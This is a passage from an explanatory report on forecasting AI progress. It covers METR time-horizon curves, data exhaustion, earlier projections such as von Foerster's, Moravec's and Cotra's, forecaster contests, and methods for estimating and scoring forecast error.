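The logistic and Weibull curves both predict higher success rates on very long tasks, and lower ones on short tasks, than a constant rate does. They agree closely on the long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12, or about 20 in Ord's own comparison. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Someone who says that AI is still far too unreliable for work that needs 99% success may well be right, but can't use these curves to predict when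 that will change.

A falling failure rate could mean that agents correct their mistakes, but Ord's original paper gives another explanation. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early and their successes at long lengths come from the easy ones. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed only once in 64 cases. Task length also matters less than the constant-rate model implies. Under that model, an AI that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of half-hour tasks, but Fithian found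 the half-hour tasks barely harder.

A falling failure rate also affects the economic argument. With k = 0.6, an agent at a tenth of a person's price stays cheaper on tasks up to 7.4 half-lives long, instead of 3.3. *On economics of a s i agents* uses the falling rate and still finds a barrier. It argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. That follows if agents become more reliable as they work. But if the falling rate comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, a new agent given an easy piece has a low failure rate from the start.

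### Running out of text

Another argument for a stall is that companies will run out of text to train models on. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the stock of text that people have written with the amount used to train models, and projected both forward. They expected companies to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, probably before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

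Much of that change came from new findings about how to use data. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages can work as well as hand-picked sources for training a model, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss. Both assumptions in the 2022 forecast had described how models were trained at the time.

The date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. Suppose the largest training set had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year. It would reach 300 trillion tokens after 3.4 years, and a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. If it grew 1.5-fold a year instead, it would take 7.4 years to reach 300 trillion.

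The 2022 date has passed, and AI progress sped up in the years before it. The revised window has just begun. Leading companies mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell how much unused text is left.

Even if companies run out of text when predicted, progress may not stop. Villalobos and colleagues said that the growth of models might slow unless companies learned to use data much more efficiently or found new sources. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts, is one such source, and video may be another. LeCun estimates in his slides that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text. He was arguing that text is a poor source to learn from, but his figures also show how little of the world's data is text. It is still an open question whether models can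 learn from video the skills they now learn from writing.

### Sceptics with deadlines

Few sceptics attach a date to a measurable claim, and those who do deserve credit. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's page doubted that any model would match the AI 2027 curve, which put that horizon at four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of under five hours and, as Ord notes, only an average result at 80%. But the 50% horizon measured a year later was 27 hours, which corresponds to roughly seven hours at 80%, more than the four the commenter had doubted.

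In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight or more of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

The items about proofs and discoveries look much less safe for Marcus than they did then. The Riemann proof shows that AI can produce an enormously long checked proof, although converting any proof from the literature is a different test. But Marcus needs AI to fail at only three of the ten items, and there is no checker for prizewinning screenplays and books. With about a year left, he could still win the bet even if AI transforms mathematics.

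Someone can expect AI progress to slow without doubting AI in general. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which has yet to appear, but also gave a median estimate of three years until AGI.

### Numbers that improve and limits that last

One way to test an argument that AI will stall is to change its main number. Halving LeCun's error rate doubles the length of answer a model can manage, and halving Ord's failure rate doubles the horizon, so neither formula sets a fixed limit. Doubling the stock of text delays its exhaustion by only about ten months if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. The finite supply of human writing is therefore a more lasting constraint, and the weak step in that argument is the inference that a shortage of text will stall progress.

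Some limits would remain no matter how good models became. If a request has two equally plausible meanings, no model can pick the right one more than half the time without a clarifying question. If testing an idea takes a year, nobody can run more than ten tests in a row in a decade, even with perfect reasoning between them.

The lack of an automatic checker is harder to classify. It probably helps explain why models did poorly on the judgment tasks that Newsroom America describes, but people may find better ways to grade such work, and models may learn some judgment from tasks that a computer can check. To predict a general stall from slow feedback, a sceptic would have to show that AI research depends mostly on slow tests. Training runs that last months are a good candidate for such tests, but they would limit how often models can improve without limiting how good they can eventually become.

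## How have earlier projections turned out, compared with expert judgment?

Earlier projections have often been right about things people can count, such as computing power, but the conclusions people drew from them have often been wrong. Expert judgment has not been reliably better. In forecasting contests since 2021, experts and professional forecasters mostly underestimated progress on the main AI benchmarks. Much of the error in the best-known long-range forecast of AI came from a measured trend that the forecaster had adjusted by judgment.

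### A date for infinite population

The oldest example isn't about AI. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula for the population in year t was

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The projected population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, or 2026.87 in the formula. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left until that date halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

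Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve by supposing that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. With their fitted numbers, growth is proportional to N^2.01, where N is the population. This is the standard equation for self-improving AI, with people in place of software and r at about 2. Li and colleagues remarked a month before the predicted date that hyperbolic growth is back, "this time as a hypothesis about software".

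The formula missed the historical estimates by only about 7% on average, and it went on working for a generation.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula at mid-year (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12 |
| 2022 | 8 | 42 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994 the population was still larger than the formula predicted. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks the formula began to falter around 1993.

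But the mechanism had stopped working much earlier. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, to 2.7% a year by 1990. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell. Because the population had been higher than the formula predicted, the totals stayed close to it for another 25 years. Anyone who checked only the totals would have kept trusting the curve long after the growth rate stopped rising.

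Demographers did better than von Foerster's formula, at least for 2000. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.3 billion people for that year, while the formula gives 7 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion. Demographers project births and deaths separately, so they can allow for a fall in either. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

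According to Cohen, the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave an error of 5.5 years either way, but even that range was too confident because it assumed the curve was right. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

It may be unfair to score the paper as a forecast, because its subtitle had a condition: population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that such growth could not last and that people should do something about it. According to the paper's calculations, stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half. Shendruk reports that the global birth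 rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

### Computers as fast as brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early projection of this kind for AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the human retina with computer programs that did similar work on images, then scaled the result up to about 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain. He extended the growth of computing power into the future and concluded that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030.

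The hardware arrived earlier than projected. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that cost around $5 million and ran at about 10¹³ operations per second. By 2017, a graphics card that cost about $700 was as fast. But in 2010, computers still had trouble naming the objects in a photograph.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil may have made the opposite pair of errors. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed about 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, or 10¹⁴ of the less precise ones that AI uses. The projection was therefore too high by a factor of 200 to 2,000, which is equivalent to 13 to 19 years of progress if computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year.

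Kurzweil also expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI forecasts for years, reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that most current forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. So Kurzweil's date for human-level AI no longer looks absurd, though hardware is far behind the schedule he based it on.

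Moravec correctly forecast the hardware but not AI, so the two forecasts need separate scores. A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn. Even on Moravec's own figure, a machine that only just matched a brain would need 30 years to go through 30 years of experience, giving researchers only one attempt in that time.

### From the brain to a date in 2052

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report addressed this gap by estimating the computing power needed to train an AI, as well as to run it. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive, according to Alexander's earlier article *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's method has four steps.

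1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI with similar abilities. One "anchor" multiplies the brain's speed by the billion or so seconds in 30 years of life, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Three others imagine a neural network about as large as a brain and differ in how long each of its practice tasks takes, from seconds to years. Another starts from the size of the human genome. The highest adds up the computing done by all animals during evolution, most of them nematode worms.
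3. Lower the requirement each year, because better algorithms need less computing power.
4. Project how much computing power the biggest spender could afford, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, becomes possible when the amount in step 4 passes the amount in step 3. Cotra didn't know which of the six anchors was right, so she spread 90% of the probability over them and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

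Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, rejected forecasts based on the brain's computing power in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that an AI would use computing power so differently from a brain that the comparison is almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. A brain uses about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He also argued that researchers would probably find new methods that made the calculation irrelevant. He expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast, and suspected that forecasters arrive at about 30 years whatever method they use, because 30 years sounds reasonable.

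In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that badly founded beliefs about AI had controlled how funders spent their money, and he gave the report's timeline as a leading example.

### The number that was wrong

Cotra's date now looks much too late, though the forecast can't be fully judged until AGI arrives. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox to trace the error to the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra's model, and a later version by Tom Davidson, had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

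Cotra's 2020 estimates were impressively close on chip prices and companies' willingness to spend. The main error, in step 3, was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency was actually tripling. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra's 30% figure combined a past trend with her own judgment. Her main source had found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She thought efficiency would be harder to improve for a transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark, so she slowed the trend to a halving about every two and a half years. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

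Suppose the average anchor is 12 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020, and that growth stays constant.

| Progress in algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra's judgment) | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 68% a year (the trend in Cotra's source) | 4.7-fold | 18.0 | 2038 |
| 200% a year, with hardware also growing faster (later data) | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

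Cotra's own date was later than the one in the first row because she expected spending growth to slow. Using the unadjusted trend would have cut the ten-year error by four years in this simple version, and better data on algorithms would have removed most of the rest. Alexander explains that the original data came from an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements, and that progress on hard tasks is faster.

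The anchors, which drew most of the ridicule, matter less. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the forecast date moves by about three years at the true growth rate. That is reassuring only if the true requirement lies near the range of the anchors, and Yudkowsky objected that we have no reason to think it does. Evidence since 2020 doesn't settle the question, and none can until somebody builds an AGI.

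The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the report only restated its assumption that Moore's law would continue. People make the same kind of objection to mathematical forecasts in general. Alexander never found this convincing, since the model does calculate something from its assumptions. But Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. He was right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weak inputs, and the algorithm forecast turned out to be the important example.

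When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its AGI date moved to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting two inputs would have given a valuable forecast six years early. But if "valuable" means agreeing with what people believe in 2026, this is a weak test, since those beliefs may be wrong too.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but the reason he gave has mostly not held up so far. He expected new methods to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has instead come largely from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Reasoning models are a partial exception, and people disagree about whether they are the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

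### Forecasters against benchmarks

Contests give a clearer comparison, because forecasters commit to numbers and every forecast is scored. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score, mid-2021 | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
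| MATH (competition problems) | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH by 2025, so progress they expected to take nearly four years took one. Two of the four results fell outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals had been sound and the errors independent, that would happen about one time in twenty. Steinhardt admitted that his own guesses would have been worse. Progress was slower than forecast on another benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

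It is hard to say that extrapolation would have won here. MATH came out in 2021, and a single score has no slope.

Forecasters who made their predictions later did better. When Steinhardt scored predictions for June 2023, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus came first, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, and both were well calibrated. AI experts from a 2022 tournament came next, followed by that tournament's "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects. The Hypermind forecasts from 2021 came last. Most of the later forecasters had already seen the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark, which probably helped them more than any difference in skill.

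The tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published its own scoring of the forecasts in 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts 24.6%. Both groups expected far too much from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) concludes that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. That fairly describes these benchmarks, though driverless cars are a well-known example of a technology that developed more slowly than experts expected.

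A more basic problem with surveys of AI researchers is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047, but when researchers in that survey were asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, it was 2116. The two questions differ, but not nearly enough to justify a gap of 69 years. Many respondents evidently had no settled view, so the median date is weak evidence even when thousands of people answer.

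### Olympiads and open problems

Before 2026, forecasters more readily gave dates for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, than for AI solving a famous open problem. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median date for the gold medal was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance.

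Superforecasters' median date for AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can reach a singularity under a smooth outside force. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

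A few individuals did better. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put it at about 8%. AI did win gold by then, which favours Yudkowsky's figure by a factor of two. This is modest evidence, since both thought it unlikely. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he expected AI in 2026, properly used, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He knew what mathematicians spend their time on and which parts a program could check, but he had no curve that led to that year.

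Häggström's bet in 2025 that AI would beat people to the Riemann hypothesis was also correct, but it gave an order and no date.

### Twenty-four hours or a hundred

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was a clearer mix of trend and judgment. She took the trend's figure for the end of the year and raised it slightly, to 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. In March she replaced that estimate with a guess of more than 100 hours.

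Cotra's January forecast looks good against METR's November figure of up to 27 hours. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 35 hours on 31 December, which is still within Cotra's range. Projecting only the long-run trend would have given too low a figure. Projecting the faster trend that METR estimated in January, a doubling every 131 days, gives about 42 hours, which would have been about as accurate as Cotra's adjusted figure.

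On METR's new tasks, Cotra's March guess is too high by more than a factor of two. But the guess was about the kind of software task in METR's old set, on which Opus 4.6 had scored 12 hours. Three doublings from February to December would raise that to 96 hours. Both forecasts could therefore turn out nearly right, each on its own set of tasks, but METR can't check the March one because the old set has too few long tasks left.

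Cotra had predicted this difficulty in March, when she wrote that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the year's best models. She also doubted that the time horizon would mean much once it reached several weeks. She argued that most software projects that take many months are made up of shorter ones, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size if other AIs could divide up the work. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, though.

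### When extrapolation did better

Extrapolation has done best where people had measured a quantity for years and forecasters were tempted to predict slower growth than the trend. The clearest case is Cotra's forecast, which assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than the measured rate given in the same report. Moravec's supercomputer forecast is another, since hardware improved faster than even his steep curve predicted.

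Judgment has done better when it included a cause that the curve left out. The United Nations' demographers knew that births and deaths could change separately, and Tao knew how mathematicians work. For AI, though, the superforecasters had to rely on something closer to a general impression of how fast things usually go.

Projections and expert judgment have both failed at the step from a measurement to human-level AI. Moravec had a good trend but no way to get from it to human-level AI, and the surveyed researchers gave answers decades apart to nearly the same question. Both were also of little use for forecasting performance on the MATH benchmark in 2021, when there was no trend to extend and nobody had much experience with the benchmark.

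These cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember forecasts for odd reasons. MacEachern thinks von Foerster's paper is remembered for its theatrical date. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and doubts the list is close to complete. Successful forecasts are just as easy to select. If 20 people each picked a year at random from a 40-year period, there is about a 79% chance that at least one would come within a year of the right answer. Kurzweil may deserve more credit than a random guesser, but being right about 2029 wouldn't be enough to show that.

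The contests are better evidence because their organisers kept every answer, but they contain fewer separate tests than they seem to. MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all depended on how quickly language models would improve, so a forecaster who underestimated that would have underestimated progress on all three. The contests show that many forecasters underestimated a particular boom. They are much weaker evidence that those forecasters' predictions for the 2030s are also too slow.

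## How can the error of a long projection be estimated?

Forecasters can estimate the error of a long projection by making many similar projections from past dates and measuring how far each one missed. These misses give a range of error that widens the further ahead the projection goes. The range covers only the kinds of surprise found in the past data, so forecasters also have to use judgment to allow for the chance that their model is wrong.

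### How fast the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made 6,391 such projections for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk. Each time, they used six years of costs to project up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with the actual costs.

They used a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

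y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Someone who fits a straight line, as METR does, treats an unusually good year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, that gain is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the new level and the shocks accumulate.

For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

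(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from the accumulating shocks. The other, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of years. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K and is the same at every distance.

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m is 5. The sum τ + τ²/m is 1.2 at one year, 13.2 at six years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is 3.3 times as large at six years as at one, and about nine times as large at twenty.

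The next table gives the typical error in multiples of K, leaving out the fraction in front.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

When a forecast looks further ahead than its record goes back (τ > m), error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast's error than the shocks do.

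In the tests, errors grew with the length of the projection much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because good years tended to follow good years. With one extra parameter to account for this, the formula matched the results at almost every length.

We can apply the basic formula to METR's 2025 forecast of when AI would reach a one-month time horizon. METR's 80% interval was about two years wide. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, and for a quantity that doubles every seven months, their results suggest yearly shocks of very roughly one doubling. Using the six yearly changes from 2019 to 2025, the formula gives an 80% range from about November 2027 to spring 2033. Even this wider range begins slightly after the date implied by the current trend, about September 2027.

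### Breaks in the trend and changes in the test

The range begins too late because growth sped up around 2024, while the formula holds μ constant. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, growth rises from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. After five years, a projection at the old rate is then 6.4 doublings too low, about twice the typical error from the formula.

The cost data contained structural breaks, and the resulting forecast misses are included in the measured errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is good evidence about the kind of break that affects chemicals and solar panels, but it is little evidence about AI, because none of the 53 technologies could do research on its own successor.

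The test was also slightly too easy. It left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known which ones to leave out.

Forecasters can watch for breaks in a trend as they happen, but this produces many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested a detector on simulated data. The detector usually found a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If we think there is a 10% chance that progress has just sped up, an alarm should raise that to only about 23%, even if the detector never misses a real acceleration.

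The formula also assumes that the unit of measurement stays the same, as dollars roughly do. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on the larger set from January 2026. One doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That difference would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months without any change in the models. Costa estimates that detecting a distortion of 10% would take about 31 models measured on both sets.

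### Simple baselines and damped trends

A backtest needs a baseline, a simple rule that a more complex method has to beat. For time horizons, one baseline assumes that the growth of the past two years will continue. If a model with dozens of parameters doesn't beat that rule when both forecast from past starting dates, its extra parameters have not yet improved its forecasts.

AI forecasters have done some backtesting. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. This was a deliberately hard test, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. But a single starting date gives one miss, and estimating a range takes many. (The comparison of time-horizon curves from March 2025 has the same limit.)

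Models based on computing power are harder to backtest. Costa found only seven AI systems with both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Anyone who tests such a model on the past also has to avoid hindsight. The AI Futures Project already knew about the acceleration of 2024 when it chose the parameters for its current model, which it built in December 2025.

Other fields have compared forecasting methods on a much larger scale. In the M competitions, entrants forecast large collections of business and economic series whose later values the organisers already have. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, simple methods did at least as well as complex ones in the first competition and in M3. The method that won M3 in effect projected only half of each fitted trend.

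Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 25 papers with numerical comparisons and found that complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. They call a method simple if its users can understand it, however many variables it has, so their figure is a warning about models that users can't understand more than about models with many parts.

Complex methods did better in later competitions. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the winner combined statistics with machine learning and was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, while all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the benchmark. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) notes that the top two entries were complex. *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reports that machine learning did best in M5, which used retail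 sales.

The newest forecasting methods are large neural networks trained on many time series and then applied to new ones. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that they matched or beat traditional methods, with the largest gains on seasonal data. On one dataset, their errors 672 steps ahead were about 6%, compared with 19% for a classical method.

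*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested forecasting methods on 7,200 newly generated series, so that no network could have seen them in training. Neither family of methods was best overall. On series that were levelling off at a ceiling, the three networks tested at long range wrongly predicted a decline.

Complex methods seem to outperform simple ones when they can learn from thousands of related series or from long, repeating histories. METR's record is a single short series with no seasonal pattern, which is closer to the conditions in which simple methods did about as well as complex ones.

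The competitions also tested whether trends should fade. In a damped trend, each period's growth is a fixed fraction φ of the growth in the period before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared damped with straight trends on the 1,001 series of the first competition. One step ahead, the average error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without.

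Damping would matter a lot for AI. Suppose time horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, and that φ is 0.8 per year.

| | Straight trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 270 hours | 170 hours |
| After 5 years | 1,400 years of work | 7 years of work |

This does not prove that the damped figure is better. Gardner and McKenzie fitted φ to each series, and their method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series because most had strong trends. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts far below the strong trends. Cotra made a similar mistake in her 2020 report when she slowed her projection of algorithmic progress by judgment. The competitions' long-range forecasts also extended only 18 months for monthly data and six years for yearly data, which is short by the standards of AI forecasts.

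### Scoring a forecast

A backtest or a contest needs a rule for scoring forecasts, and an obvious rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster's belief is right, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

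A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. The Brier score is a proper rule that squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

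Forecasters can score a range with the pinball loss, which Ebrahim and colleagues used in their comparison. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome y a probability p of falling below a value q. The loss is p × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) if it is below.

The next table scores Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 alongside invented forecasts. It assumes that the leading time horizon turns out to be 35 hours, as it would if the current trend continued. Distances are in doublings, and each score is the average of the three losses, so lower is better.

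| Forecast (20th percentile, median, 80th percentile) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Cotra: 15, 24, 40 hours | 0.19 |
| Same median, too narrow: 22, 24, 26 hours | 0.25 |
| Same median, very wide: 5, 24, 115 hours | 0.39 |
| Confident and too high: 80, 100, 125 hours | 0.69 |

The first three forecasts have the same median, so anyone who compared only medians would call them equally good.

One good score doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. If such a forecaster publishes five 80% ranges, there is a 74% chance that at least four contain the outcome. The chance is still 34% for a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes. Telling these two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence takes about 30 independent forecasts.

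AI forecasts are far from independent, since one surprise in the growth of time horizons affects them all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check calibration. Forecasters could build a record by publishing ranges every quarter for the next quarter's results. That would test their short-range skill, but forecasters who do well at three months may still do badly at ten years.

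Fithian and Nguyen used proper scores to compare ways of predicting which tasks a model will complete. On 11 of the 12 measures, METR's usual method scored worse than a version that gives every model's success curve the same steepness. But these scores don't use release dates, so they can't show which trend curve best predicts next year's horizons.

### Averaging over curve shapes

When several curves fit equally well, a forecaster can give each a weight and combine their predictions. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data fitted four curves and calculated when each would reach a horizon of 125 years. Three almost certainly reach it by the end of 2033, while the saturating curve almost never does. The combined chance of reaching it by then is about three-quarters if the curves have equal weights, and nearly 90% if the saturating curve has a weight of 10%.

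The data can't determine the weights, so the weight on saturation is an opinion. Stating it still helps, because readers who disagree can substitute their own number, which they can't do if a forecaster shows only the exponential.

The estimated error also depends on how forecasters combine the models' predictions. Suppose one model gives an 80% range of 2028 to 2030 and another gives 2034 to 2036. Averaging the end points gives 2031 to 2033, which is unlikely under both models. Mixing the two distributions gives a range from about 2028 to 2036, which reflects the disagreement. Ebrahim and colleagues averaged the percentiles in their combined forecast, and they note that this gives a narrower range than mixing when the methods disagree.

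Averaging forecasts has a good record for single best guesses. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in the M4 competition were combinations, and that a plain equal-weight average came third on yearly series. Averaging helps because errors cancel. Averaging four forecasts with independent errors of the same size halves the typical error, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

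AI forecasts are probably highly correlated. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample of the public record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon measurements. The same few people chose the inputs for all the AI Futures methods, and Ge and colleagues fitted sigmoids, exponentials and flexible splines to one set of METR data. A weighted mixture of all the curve shapes would be easy to calculate, but most published AI forecasts start from one preferred curve.

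### Finding the decisive parameter

In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster varies one input at a time over its plausible range and records how much the result changes. Better measurement is most useful for the input that changes the result most.

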